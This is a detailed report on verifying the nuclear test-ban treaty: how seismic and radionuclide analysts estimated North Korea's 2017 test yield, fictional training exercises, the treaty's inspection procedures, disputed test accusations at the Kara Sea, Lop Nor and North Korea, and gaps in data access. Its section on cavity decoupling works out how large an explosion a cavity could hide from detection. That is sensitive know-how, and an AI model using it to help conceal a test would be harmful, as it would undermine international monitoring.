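The third comparison is between body waves and surface waves, which travel along the ground and oscillate more slowly. An earthquake may break several kilometres of fault over a few seconds, which generates strong surface waves. An explosion of the same body-wave magnitude releases its energy from a small cavity in a fraction of a second, so its surface waves are weaker. Analysts calculate a magnitude from each kind of wave, and a body-wave magnitude that is high relative to the surface-wave magnitude suggests an explosion.

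The German scientists also reconstructed the movement at the source from the full recordings. About 60 percent of it was a uniform outward push, which an ordinary earthquake does not produce. They think the mountain obscured part of this pattern because its slopes turned some of the explosion's energy into S waves.

The method was also useful for a second event, about eight minutes later at about the same spot. About 65 percent of the movement was inward, which suggested that the cavity left by the explosion had collapsed, although the location and shallow depth might have suggested another bomb. The IDC had already said that the second event was not an explosion, and in April 2018 it added that the evidence was consistent with a collapse. NORSAR thought the signal looked like a natural earthquake but suggested that tunnels might have collapsed. The three explanations differ somewhat, but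 none is a second test.

### Why the yields differed

Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from its body-wave magnitude. NORSAR gives a common relation, in which the yield is in kilotons of TNT and the logarithm is to base 10:

magnitude = 0.75 × log(yield) + k

The constant k depends on the test site, including how well its rock transmits the shock. Scientists can determine it from explosions of known yield at the same site, but North Korea has never published reliable yields. NORSAR therefore used a value of 4.3 from Novaya Zemlya, a Russian test site in the Arctic. At magnitude 6.1, the logarithm of the yield is (6.1 − 4.3) / 0.75 = 2.4, which gives about 250 kilotons.

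The estimated yield is very sensitive to both the magnitude and the constant. With the same constant, a magnitude of 6.3 gives about 464 kilotons, so a difference of 0.2 nearly doubles the estimate. If the rock under Mount Mantap transmits the shock better than NORSAR assumed and the right constant is 4.45, magnitude 6.1 gives 158 kilotons and 6.3 gives 293. Seismologists often disagree by this much on both inputs.

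Institutions in several countries estimated the size of North Korea's nuclear test on 3 September 2017. Intel Today's blog post *Two Years Ago — NORTH KOREA H-Bomb* (2019) collects the first magnitudes from several countries, and NORSAR published its own first estimate in *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017). CSIS's *North Korea Conducts 6th Nuclear Test* (2017) reports a yield from South Korea's weather agency, and The Day's *North Korea nuclear test maybe have been twice as strong* gives American estimates. Only the Norwegian and German figures below come from institutions identified here as national data centres. Most of the others come from earthquake agencies or intelligence services.

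| Country or body | Magnitude | Yield in kilotons | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 5.8, then 6.1 | None given | CTBTO |
| Norway | 5.8, then 6.1 | 120, then 250 | NORSAR |
| Germany | 6.1, then 6.2 | About 400, possibly as low as 160 | Intel Today; Gaebler and colleagues |
| South Korea | 5.7 | 50 to 60 | Intel Today; CSIS |
| Japan | 6.1 | None given | Intel Today |
| China | 6.3 | None given | Intel Today |
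| Italy | 6.3 | None given | INGV |
| United States | 5.2, then 6.3 | 140; early range of 70 to 280 | Intel Today; The Day |

The American magnitudes come from the US Geological Survey, while the yields come from the intelligence agencies and the Air Force's monitoring centre, so the two may be based on different measurements.

Magnitude estimates differ partly because each agency averages over its own selection of stations, and the rock beneath a station can strengthen or weaken a signal. The German scientists used the same 15 network stations for all six North Korean tests to make them comparable. The choice of frequencies also matters. NORSAR explained in Intel Today's *Significant Uncertainties in the Yield Estimate of North Korea H Bomb* (2017) that it raised its magnitude for the sixth test from 5.8 to 6.1 after including the signal's lowest frequencies. Large explosions release more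 of their energy at low frequencies, so a method that suited the five smaller tests underestimated the sixth.

Two factors account for practically all of the difference between Norway's estimate of 250 kilotons and Germany's of 400. Germany's magnitude was 0.1 higher, which multiplies the yield by 1.36. The German scientists also used a relation developed for Novaya Zemlya, but their figures imply a constant of about 4.25, which multiplies the yield by another 1.17.

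Gaebler and colleagues regard 400 kilotons as an upper limit. They calculate that the direct P wave and its echo reached distant stations almost together, and that the mountain's shape had strengthened the echo, which raised the magnitude by about 0.1. They also think that the standard distance corrections, which seismologists derived for earthquakes, add about 0.2 to the magnitude of a shallow explosion. Subtracting both gives a magnitude of 5.9 and a yield of about 160 kilotons.

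In *Yield Estimate (230 kt) for a Mueller-Murphy Model*, Chaves, Lay and Voytan started from a higher magnitude, the American 6.3, but estimated a lower yield of 230 kilotons. They modelled the waves in detail and assumed that the explosion had extensively damaged the surrounding rock. NORSAR's formula would have given about twice that yield for the same magnitude.

None of this cast doubt on whether a test had taken place. That conclusion depended on the location, the wave pattern and the approximate size of the explosion, which were all clear despite the disagreement over magnitude. Even the lowest South Korean figure is more than three times the Hiroshima yield. But a government could not have used the shared data to work out precisely how powerful North Korea's bombs had become. It would have done better to report a range and state which constant it had used.

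### Looking for proof that the blast was nuclear

Seismic waves from chemical and nuclear explosions can look the same. The CTBTO therefore stated in 2017 that it could classify the explosion as nuclear only after detecting airborne radioactivity from it. Xenon is the best candidate for detection after an underground test, because this gas hardly reacts with anything and so can seep through cracks in the rock. Nuclear fission produces several radioactive forms of xenon, and their proportions can help distinguish a bomb from a reactor.

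The CTBTO allows up to two weeks for the gas to reach a station and up to two more days to collect and measure a sample. If analysts find an unusual amount, they use weather records to simulate the winds. They can run the simulation backward from the station to see where the air had been, or forward from a suspected site to see which stations the gas should have reached. Forward runs also help them interpret a lack of detections, since a station that was never downwind could not have detected a leak.

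In September 2017, the wind blew north-east from the test site towards the network's radionuclide station at Ussuriysk in Russia. According to Gaebler and colleagues, that station was not operating at the time. In the model, the air missed the station at Takasaki in Japan, and stations farther away could have detected only a larger leak. The lack of an early detection is therefore weak evidence that no gas escaped.

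South Korea announced on 13 September that it had detected xenon-133 with its own equipment and linked it to the test. News reports treated the detection as proof that the xenon came from the explosion. The German scientists ran the wind model backward from seven of the South Korean samples and concluded that the air most likely to have contributed to all seven had passed over the area of Yongbyon, North Korea's nuclear research centre, rather than the test site.

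Ussuriysk was working again by October and recorded three peaks of xenon-133. The peaks came on days when the German forward simulations showed air from the test site reaching the station, and a small leak would have been enough to explain them. But the scientists could not rule out other sources in the region, and they could not confirm a second form of xenon that would have strengthened the case for a bomb. They called the readings consistent with a delayed leak. In its April 2018 update, CTBTO said that no radioactivity from the test had been detected.

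Without conclusive radioactive evidence, governments had to judge the explosion from other evidence. It was very large, it took place at a known test site, and the state responsible had announced it. The yield alone was a strong argument that it was nuclear, because a chemical explosion of 160 kilotons would require roughly 160,000 tonnes of TNT inside the mountain. Gaebler and colleagues concluded that it was a nuclear test, although the physical proof CTBTO had asked for was missing.

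The monitoring data did not show whether North Korea had tested a hydrogen bomb. Seismic waves look the same for fusion and fission devices of equal yield, and the xenon data did not help. NORSAR considered North Korea's claim more credible than before because of the size of the explosion. But the German scientists pointed out that Britain had tested a 720-kiloton boosted fission device in 1957, well above even their highest estimate for the North Korean test.

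### Practising on invented violations

Real tests are too rare to give analysts much practice. At a workshop in Kyiv in 2006, national data centres proposed exercises in which they would investigate a fictional violation. *The National Data Centres Preparedness Exercises (NPE)* (Gestermann, Bönnemann and Ceranna, 2011) describes the early rounds. The German centre organizes the exercises with support from Austria and the CTBTO, and every national data centre may take part. The 2007 and 2008 exercises used seismic data, and the organizers added infrasound and more radionuclide evidence in 2009. In 2010, they gave participants a simulated release of xenon and left them to find the event that caused it.

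The exercises also test the IDC's products and give less experienced centres a chance to share experience with others. For the 2013 round, the organizers simulated radioactive traces from an event in an invented state called Frisia. Around 100 experts discussed the results in Vienna the following May, according to CTBTO's *National Data Centre experts share experiences and expertise* (2014). They came from countries including Japan, Jordan, Paraguay, the Solomon Islands and Zambia, though some may not have taken part in the exercise.

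The 2019 exercise tested the expert help the IDC owes states. *National Data Centre Preparedness Exercise (NPE) 2019* (Ross, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2021) describes a fictional Alpine state that reports an accident at a research reactor. The state has actually set fire to spent fuel to distract from xenon leaking from a secret nuclear explosion beneath Lake Constance. A suspicious neighbour, Eastria, then sends its own measurements to the IDC in Vienna and asks for help. This was the first request the IDC had received for this kind of expert analysis.

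The IDC replied within 14 days. Its experts ran wind models and noticed that two sets of xenon measurements might be connected. Eastria had also asked them to search for events missing from the IDC's lists, but they considered only listed events and pointed to a small earthquake at Lake Constance. The organizers had based their explosion on a different earthquake there, of magnitude 3.7, which the IDC's processing had not detected. A government that asks the IDC for help may therefore not learn of an event that the network missed, and may need recordings from nearby national stations to find it.

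Ross and colleagues also admit to mistakes, such as swapping the values for two forms of caesium, which made the radioactive evidence harder to interpret. When they presented the solution in June 2021, the national centres had not yet had an occasion to share their results. Published accounts of the exercises describe the scenarios in far more detail than the participants' performance, so they are weak evidence of how many centres could solve a real case.

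The 2024 exercise was about a false accusation. In *The challenging multi-technology scenario of the NPE 2024*, Ross, Steinberg and colleagues invented a state called Andlantis, which asks other centres to help interpret its national data and hints that its southern neighbour, Bezores, has tested a bomb. Andlantis's seismic recordings show the outward push of an explosion. Its infrasound recordings from one site resemble the signals of North Korea's 2013 test, while those from a second site are inconclusive. Andlantis withholds the sensors' positions on security grounds, so participants had to work them out by matching the shape of an island in "leaked" satellite pictures.

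Andlantis also pointed to real xenon detections in Germany and Sweden. A wind model showed that the xenon could have come from Bezores, but a medical isotope plant in Fleurus, Belgium, was a better match. Andlantis later released its own xenon measurements, invented by the organizers, with isotope proportions that matched a delayed leak from a nuclear explosion.

The accusation failed because the times on Andlantis's seismic recordings were wrong by two hours. Andlantis had cited a signal at one of the treaty's hydroacoustic stations, about 5,500 kilometres away, as further evidence. Sound takes about an hour to travel that far through the sea, but the signal had arrived about three hours after the time on the seismic recordings. Leaving out Andlantis's stations one at a time would not have exposed the error, because when every clock is wrong by the same amount, the stations' times are still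 consistent with each other and the calculated location does not change. Participants needed a recording from outside Andlantis's control to notice the discrepancy.

After correcting the time, they could find the real event in the IDC's reviewed bulletin, an earthquake near Terceira in the Azores on 14 January 2024. The shared recordings showed the usual characteristics of an earthquake, and xenon levels at the treaty's stations were within their normal range. There had been no nuclear test, and Andlantis had manipulated its data to incriminate its neighbour.

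## Disputing a great power's claim: the procedure and three cases

The organizers of the Andlantis exercise knew from the start that nobody had tested a bomb. In a real dispute, the accused government may be the only one that knows whether a test took place, and a small state that doubts either side needs a way to press for an answer. The treaty sets out a detailed procedure for this. Because the treaty is not yet in force, disputes over alleged secret tests have so far taken place in news conferences, scientific journals and intelligence reviews.

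### Asking for an explanation

Once the treaty is in force, a state that suspects a test can ask for an explanation, an inspection, or both. Under paragraph 29 of Article IV, states should first try to clear up a concern among themselves "whenever possible", but this does not limit their right to request an inspection. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) describes three formal ways to ask.

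The simplest option is to put the question directly to the suspected state, which must answer within 48 hours. A state can also ask the Director-General, who heads the Technical Secretariat, for any relevant information the staff hold. A third option is to go through the Executive Council, which forwards the question within 24 hours. The suspected state then has 48 hours to reply, and the Council passes on the reply within another 24. If the asking state finds the reply inadequate, it can ask for more. If it is still dissatisfied, it can call for a Council meeting and take part even if it is not a member. Because the Council tells all other states parties about the question and the reply, this route suits a small state that wants witnesses. A state that wants to avoid a public quarrel is better served by asking directly.

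The treaty can make a government reply on time, but the reply may still be uninformative. 45 states used a similar clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention after international inspectors confirmed that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with the nerve agent Novichok. Russia questioned whether the poisoning had happened, circulated confidential correspondence with other governments, and made requests of its own. In 2003, Britain reported better results from quietly and informally asking other states about their chemical declarations. Some governments had corrected their declarations, and some had invited British officials to visit a facility.

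Nobody has settled how clarification would work under the test-ban treaty. According to Chalmers and Wingo, a working group of the Preparatory Commission began drafting guidelines and template letters in 2002, shelved them a year later and has not returned to them.

### Asking for an inspection

An inspection request must be based on data from the International Monitoring System (IMS), technical information from a state's own monitoring, or both. It must also include the result of any attempt at clarification or explain why the requesting state did not make one. Israel, India and Pakistan wanted clarification to be compulsory before the Council considered a request. Other negotiators feared the delay, because some of the evidence inspectors look for fades quickly.

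The treaty text published by CTBTO sets a tight timetable.

| Step | Time limit | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Director-General passes the request to the suspected state | 6 hours after receiving it | None |
| Suspected state explains itself | 72 hours after the Director-General asks | None |
| Council decides | 96 hours after receiving the request | At least 30 of 51 members must vote yes |
| Inspectors arrive | 6 days after the Council receives the request | None |
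| Inspectors report on progress | 25 days after approval | Inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes to stop it |
| Inspection ends | 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension | A majority of all members must approve an extension |

The first vote is the hardest for the requesting state. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can block an inspection by not voting for it. Once inspectors are at work, the requesting state has the advantage, because opponents need 26 votes to stop them. Drilling, which may be the only way to reach radioactive material deep underground, also needs approval from a majority of all members.

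A small state takes some risk by requesting an inspection. If the Council finds the request "frivolous or abusive", it can charge the state for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections or serve on the Council. A request based on honest suspicion and weak data should not meet that description, but the Council decides whether it does.

The suspected state also has some protection. It can use its right to confidentiality during the inspection, although it must then try to show its compliance in another way. It may refuse an observer from the requesting state, but the inspection report will record the refusal. The inspectors report their findings, and the Council considers whether anyone has broken the treaty.

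None of these steps is available today. A signatory can still examine the shared data, ask the International Data Centre (IDC) for technical help, raise the matter through ordinary diplomacy and publish what it finds. It can also invite others to visit a test site or accept such an invitation, but no state has to open a site or answer within 48 hours.

### The Kara Sea, August 1997

On 16 August 1997, less than a year after the treaty opened for signature, a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 struck beneath the Kara Sea, near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has its nuclear test site. American intelligence had noticed activity at the site that month, and early American analysis suggested an explosion close to it. The United States asked Russia for an explanation, and by the end of August the American press was reporting that officials suspected a nuclear test. Russia said the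 tremor was an earthquake at sea.

The United States had its own satellite pictures and seismic data. Its prototype IDC collected recordings from stations in several northern countries and shared them with other participants. Universities could also use recordings from open scientific networks.

The location was the first problem for the accusation. Seismologists using stations in Scandinavia and the Arctic placed the tremor under the sea, about 130 kilometres south-east of the test site. Nothing the Russians were doing at the site could have caused a tremor that far away. The satellite pictures and the tremor had seemed connected mainly because they came at about the same time.

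Norway's NORSAR also found a second, much smaller tremor on recordings from its sensors on Spitsbergen. It came from about the same place some four hours later. Earthquakes often have aftershocks, so this favoured a natural cause. It was not proof, because the cavity left by an explosion can also collapse hours later and cause a tremor.

In the journal *Nature* that October, Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim, seismologists at Columbia University, compared the 1997 tremor with the last Soviet nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya, in 1990. A station at Kevo in northern Finland had recorded both. The tremor had much stronger S waves relative to its P waves than the nuclear test did, and they concluded that it was an earthquake.

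In early November the CIA released the conclusions of a panel of outside experts, and the US government no longer claimed that Russia might have tested a bomb. The panel found that the tremor was almost certainly unconnected with the activity at the test site and was not nuclear. It was more cautious about the cause than the academic seismologists, and said that seismic data could not establish with certainty whether the tremor was an earthquake or an explosion.

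The suspicion was withdrawn after about eleven weeks, though outside scientists had disputed it much earlier. The panel could also see secret American evidence, so the open recordings may not be the only reason for the withdrawal. But they made the suspicion hard to maintain, because seismologists in other countries could work out for themselves that the tremor was in the wrong place.

### Lop Nor, June 2020

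The second accusation concerned a much weaker signal. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled the explosions underground to hide them and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. A 2019 US report had expressed concern about activity at Lop Nor, China's test site, but had not directly accused China of a violation.

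Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details on 17 February. A seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nor, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 UTC. Yeaw called it "a singular explosion" and said the data did not fit an earthquake or a mining blast, as Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* reports.

The station in Kazakhstan, PS23, belongs to the IMS, so the main evidence the United States has made public is a recording that every signatory can obtain and analyse. Washington may also have evidence that others can't see. When a reporter asked Yeaw whether there was intelligence beyond the seismic readings, he declined to answer, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

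China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before accusing China. The United States therefore had a possible motive to exaggerate, and China had an obvious one to deny a test.

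On 6 February, the CTBTO first responded that its network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion at the time of the alleged test, and that closer analysis had not changed this. On 17 February, it added that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", far below the 500 tonnes at which the network can identify a test, and that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone (CTBTO, 2026). A government that read only the first statement might have thought it cleared China, but the signals were too weak to show whether China had conducted a test.

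The second statement also gave coordinates, which put the two events about 60 kilometres apart and both roughly 100 kilometres south-east of the area where China tested until 1996. Law in Action's blog post *Can it Be An Earthquake?* mentions that an explosion and the collapse of the cavity it leaves can produce two closely spaced jolts. Both events would then have happened in the same place, so the coordinates, if accurate, count against this explanation. However, analysts cannot locate such weak signals precisely.

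The uncertain location would also make an inspection difficult. The treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 kilometres in any direction, so a single inspection could not cover both points. Short-lived radioactive evidence from 2020 would have decayed long ago.

NORSAR checked the claim and published its findings on 19 February. It found a small signal at the right time from the Lop Nor region but could not determine the exact location. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, which is consistent with an explosion. But earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when analysts have data from only one good station. An earthquake sends out stronger P waves in some directions and stronger S waves in others, so a single station may be where the S waves are weak. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute that a test had taken place.

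Four years earlier, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk had analysed a larger event near Lop Nor in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (2022). They reported a magnitude of 4.8 and found that recordings from several parts of central Asia looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of Chinese nuclear tests. An event of that magnitude produces waves about a hundred times as large as those of the 2020 event. The problem in 2020 was therefore the small signal more than any general difficulty in monitoring Lop Nor.

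### Looking for other evidence

Satellite pictures did not help much. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that China could have used another part of the site, or tested in the tunnel without leaving signs visible from above. Two pictures three months apart could also miss activity that began and ended between them.

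They also searched public earthquake catalogues for that day and found nothing at Lop Nor. The nearest event of interest was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away, at 10:38 UTC. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that the IDC's reviewed bulletin also contains an event at that time, the only one in the wider region that day. A government that relied on the bulletin would have found no entry for 09:18, so its analysts would have had to use the raw recordings to check the American claim.

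Kitov's preprint shows how much the bulletin can miss. He reprocessed the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 using waveform cross-correlation, which searches new recordings for the shape of a known event's signal. Ordinary detection looks for a rise in signal strength above the background noise. A matching shape can stand out even when that rise is too small, and Kitov says this lets analysts detect events about ten times weaker.

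Kitov used templates from 76 earlier events and found 30 possible events in three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggests that many came from mines and other industry. No analyst has reviewed these automatic results, and Kitov does not say that any of them is the 09:18 event. The method works best when the new event is within a few kilometres of an earlier one, so it could miss an explosion at a new location. His results make it more plausible that a weak tremor near Lop Nor had an ordinary cause, but they do not show what caused the 09:18 event.

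On 17 February, *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation. PISM considers it possible that the Americans misread incomplete data, or mistook a large conventional explosion or a permitted experiment for a nuclear test. But it also gives a reason to take them seriously. The intelligence assessments date from the previous administration, and because members of Congress with access to them have not objected, PISM infers that the analysts had high confidence in their sources. This evidence is indirect, since the members may have other reasons for saying nothing.

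The parties might disagree even if they had the same evidence. The United States counts any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, as a nuclear explosion. Liang writes that all the negotiating parties shared this understanding, while Rodgers and Bermudez say there is no agreed definition. The treaty text does not define the term. A seismic station cannot distinguish an experiment just below this threshold from one just above it, because both may release very little nuclear energy compared with the energy from the conventional explosives.

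### How much a cavity could hide

The American case depends on muffling, which specialists call decoupling. When a bomb explodes tightly surrounded by rock, it pushes directly on the rock and sends out strong seismic waves. Dengler (2026) explains in *Not My Fault* that in a large underground cavity, much of the energy instead goes into heating and compressing the air. The rock around the cavity receives a weaker push, so a distant station records what looks like a much smaller explosion.

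A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds roughly to an explosion of 5 tonnes of TNT, if the explosion is fully coupled, meaning not muffled. With a site constant of 4.45, the relation between magnitude and yield gives the logarithm of the yield in kilotons as (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27, or a yield of about 0.0054 kilotons. The strongest muffling on record reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70, so an explosion of about 380 tonnes with the same muffling would look like one of 5 tonnes.

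The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table below gives the yield in tonnes that would produce magnitude 2.75. The first two rows use the two site constants from the discussion of North Korea's 2017 test. In the third row, the magnitude rises by 1 instead of 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield.

| Assumption | No muffling | Factor of 20 | Factor of 40 | Factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
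| Constant 4.45, slope 0.75 | 5 | 110 | 220 | 380 |
| Constant 4.3, slope 0.75 | 9 | 170 | 340 | 600 |
| Constant 4.45, slope 1 | 20 | 400 | 800 | 1,400 |

These figures are estimates, not measurements of the event. Seismologists developed the relation for explosions of kilotons and more, and 5 tonnes is at least two hundred times smaller. A modest error in the slope changes the estimated yield several-fold that far outside the range. Ben Dando, who heads seismology and verification at NORSAR, told NPR that a fully coupled explosion of this magnitude would be perhaps tens of tons. He thought a cavity could hide an explosion of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. His figures are closer to the third row than to the first. All of these figures assume that there was an explosion, which is the point in dispute.

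The factor of 70 comes from an explosion in a salt dome and is probably too high for Lop Nor, where Liang notes that China's past tests were in granite or other rock. Liang cites a 2012 estimate by the US National Academies that seems a better guide. It says that a cavity in hard rock would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of only 20 to 40, which would mean a yield of 110 to 220 tonnes under the first row's assumptions. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nor suitable for muffling because it lies in a salt lake, but salt on the surface of a lake bed does not mean that there is thick salt around the test tunnels.

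A tester would also have to dig the cavity. Kitov estimates that hiding about 1 kiloton would take one with a radius of roughly 20 metres. If the necessary volume is proportional to the yield, 380 tonnes would need a radius of about 14 metres, which means removing nearly 13,000 cubic metres of rock. A spherical cavity works best. Long, tunnel-like cavities reduced the apparent yield of chemical explosions by a factor of only about 5 to 10. In hard rock, radioactive gas might also escape through cracks and reveal the test.

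These difficulties make a large hidden test less likely but do not rule out a small one. A test's size also affects what China could have gained from it. The National Academies estimated that tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, while tests of up to a kiloton could help improve the design of more advanced weapons.

On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) describes the experiment as imitating a muffled nuclear explosion of the kind the United States accuses China of conducting. The measurements could help seismologists interpret the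 2020 recording. But if Washington keeps the measurements secret, other countries will be no better able to check its conclusion.

### North Korea, May 2010

The third case began with a scientist rather than a government. In May 2010, the treaty's stations and South Korea's own equipment detected unusual radioactive substances in the air in South Korea, Japan and Russia. North Korea had just announced that it had achieved nuclear fusion, a claim few outside experts believed.

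Lars-Erik De Geer, a radionuclide specialist at Sweden's defence research agency, analysed the detections in a 2012 paper in *Science & Global Security*. The detected substances included two forms of xenon, along with barium-140 and lanthanum-140. Fission produces barium-140, which has a half-life of nearly 13 days and decays into lanthanum-140, which has a half-life of less than two days. The ratio of lanthanum to barium rises at a known rate at first, so specialists can use it to estimate when the fission took place. De Geer concluded that North Korea had probably conducted two small nuclear tests, one in April and one in May, with yields equivalent to roughly 50 to 200 tonnes of TNT.

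De Geer's argument had a serious gap, because nobody had reported a seismic signal from either test. David Schaff, Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards, all at Columbia, replied in the same journal later that year. They searched recordings from Mudanjiang in north-eastern China, an open station about 370 kilometres from North Korea's test site, and found no sign of an explosion at the proposed times. The station could have detected a fully coupled (unmuffled) explosion of only a few tonnes near the test site. Tests as large as De Geer had proposed could have escaped detection only with very effective muffling. Muffling by a factor of 70 would have made explosions of 50 to 200 tonnes look like ones of about 0.7 to 3 tonnes.

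De Geer argued in a further analysis in 2013 that there had been a single test, on 11 May 2010. Two years later, Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen, seismologists in China, appeared to find the missing seismic signal, and the radioactive and seismic evidence now seemed to agree. They used recordings of North Korea's known tests as templates and found a tiny event near the test site early on 12 May. They estimated its magnitude at about 1.4 and its yield at about 3 tonnes, and interpreted it as a nuclear test.

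Kim, Richards and Schaff then re-examined the 2010 event with Karl Koch, a seismologist at Germany's geological institute. In 2017 they published a comparison of its P and S waves with those of known explosions and earthquakes in the region, using some data from stations closer to the event. It looked like an earthquake. Zhang and Wen had probably found a real tremor but misidentified its cause.

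Open data therefore made the alarm possible and later provided the strongest reasons to doubt it. The correction took about five years from De Geer's first paper, far too long for a government deciding how to respond to an alleged test. It was also incomplete, because the seismic work made a nuclear test unlikely but did not explain where the barium and xenon had come from.

### Why one accuser gave way

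The three cases differ in how much the shared and open data could settle, and in what the accuser did next.

| Case | What the data settled | What they left open | The accuser's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kara Sea, 1997 | The tremor was under the sea, far from the test site | Complete certainty that it was an earthquake | The United States withdrew its suspicion |
| Lop Nor, 2020 | There were weak seismic signals, far below those of an unmuffled 500-tonne test | Their cause and exact location, and whether a cavity had muffled an explosion | The United States has maintained its accusation |
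| North Korea, 2010 | There was no unmuffled test of the size first proposed, and the tiny tremor was probably an earthquake | The source of the radioactive material | De Geer reduced his claim from two tests to one |

The Kara Sea accusation was easier to refute partly because the event was larger. Several stations recorded it well enough to locate it, and Kevo had a recording of a known nuclear test for comparison. It also helped that the US government let outside experts review its secret evidence and published a conclusion that contradicted its earlier suspicion, though the treaty required neither.

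In the Lop Nor case, the main public recording cannot settle the dispute, and the United States has not disclosed whether it has better evidence. ExchangeMonitor's *US intelligence* (2026) reports that later in February 2026, sources familiar with American intelligence were still describing the event as a nuclear test. A small state can examine the shared data and conclude, as NORSAR did, that the data do not justify the certainty of the US claim. That is a sound reason not to endorse the accusation, but it is not grounds for declaring China innocent.

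## Why equal access has not meant equal ability to check

NORSAR published its analysis of the 2020 Lop Nor event two days after the United States released the details of its accusation. Nearly every government had a right to the same recordings, but many had nobody who could analyse them, and some had never set up the account needed to receive them.

### Who has access and who uses it

To get the data, a government opens a Secure Signatory Account and names the people who may log in. It can then designate a national data centre. In August 2025, CTBTO counted about 2,000 authorized users in 153 states. The other 34 signatories (18 percent) had no access. CTBTO also said some states with access make little use of it, but didn't say how many.

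The table combines these figures with others from CTBTO's annual report for 2025.

| Measure | Count | Date | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with access | 153 of 187 | August 2025 | Whether anyone logs in |
| Authorized users | About 2,000 | August 2025 | How many each state has |
| Accounts created or reactivated since 2022 | 13 | End of 2025 | How many have lapsed again |
| Data centres established or re-established since 2022 | 17 | End of 2025 | How many centres work in total |
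| Sets of equipment supplied since 2022 | 19 | End of 2025 | Whether anyone uses them |
| Data centres that tested new analysis software | 25 | July 2025 | Active centres that did not take part |

Most of these figures count permissions and deliveries. Authorized users can include both an official who opens one bulletin a year and a seismologist who downloads waveforms every morning. The number of centres that tested the software, 25, is a better guide to how many have working analysts, but it is only a minimum, since a busy centre may have had no time for testing.

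Use of the data seems to be growing. The CTBTO's SeedLink service supplied an average of 600 gigabytes of recordings a month in 2024 and 1.8 terabytes a month by the end of 2025. But a few well-equipped centres could account for the whole increase.

A state can take decades to get a working connection after signing the treaty. Comoros signed in December 1996. The International Data Centre (IDC) invited Comorian experts to a workshop on seismic analysis in Namibia in 2017. Comoros ratified the treaty in 2021, and its data centre joined the CTBTO's communications network in 2025.

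### Accounts, equipment and training

Efforts to close this gap began before the current programme. In 2010, for example, the European Union selected 29 African and eight Latin American countries for help setting up accounts. CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes a broader effort that the CTBTO began in 2022.

The CTBTO first helps a government open an account and designate a data centre. The paperwork can be an obstacle, so in 2025 CTBTO staff translated the designation form into French for the French-speaking states that still had no centre.

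The CTBTO then provides the equipment, which it calls a Capacity Building System. The initiative gives priority to the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. In 2025 it equipped centres in Djibouti, Eswatini, the Gambia, Solomon Islands and Yemen. The CTBTO also installed systems in five other countries that year, including Mexico and South Africa.

The standard software, "NDC in a box", is free. One package handles seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound recordings. It includes SeisComP, a program for processing earthquake data, and Geotool, which analysts use to review events by hand. The other package handles radioactivity measurements and contains the same version of the analysis program that the IDC uses, so a small centre can repeat the IDC's work on a radionuclide sample. A small centre can also combine the shared recordings with those from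 local stations.

Training is the last step. In 2025 about 560 people attended 24 events, but only six were courses on building up a national data centre. Eight were for monitoring station operators, and the rest were workshops and expert meetings. Since 1999 the CTBTO has trained more than 12,700 data-centre staff and station operators. A separate programme brought 16 experts, from countries including Ghana, Iran, Madagascar and Uganda, to the working group in Vienna where signatories discuss the verification system. The EU and Italy helped pay for it (CTBTO, 2025).

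There is little evidence of how many centres stay active after this help. The CTBTO's wording suggests that some do not, because a centre that needs re-establishing must have stopped working. At the end of 2025, CTBTO staff were still assessing the initiative's effects by interviewing people at the new centres and examining how much data the centres used. They were also developing ways to measure whether training works.

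Some of the new centres will probably lapse. Trained analysts can leave for better jobs, and suspected nuclear tests are so rare that a centre with no other purpose has almost nothing to do. A centre inside an earthquake service is more likely to last, because its staff use the same skills to locate earthquakes in their normal work. Jamaica, for instance, uses the Earthquake Unit at the University of the West Indies as its national data centre.

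### The stations belong to their hosts

Even a state with good analysts can analyze only the data that other countries send. Each station belongs to the state that hosts it, and Giovannini (2021) notes in *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* that states send their data voluntarily while the treaty is not in force. A 2019 case illustrates the problem.

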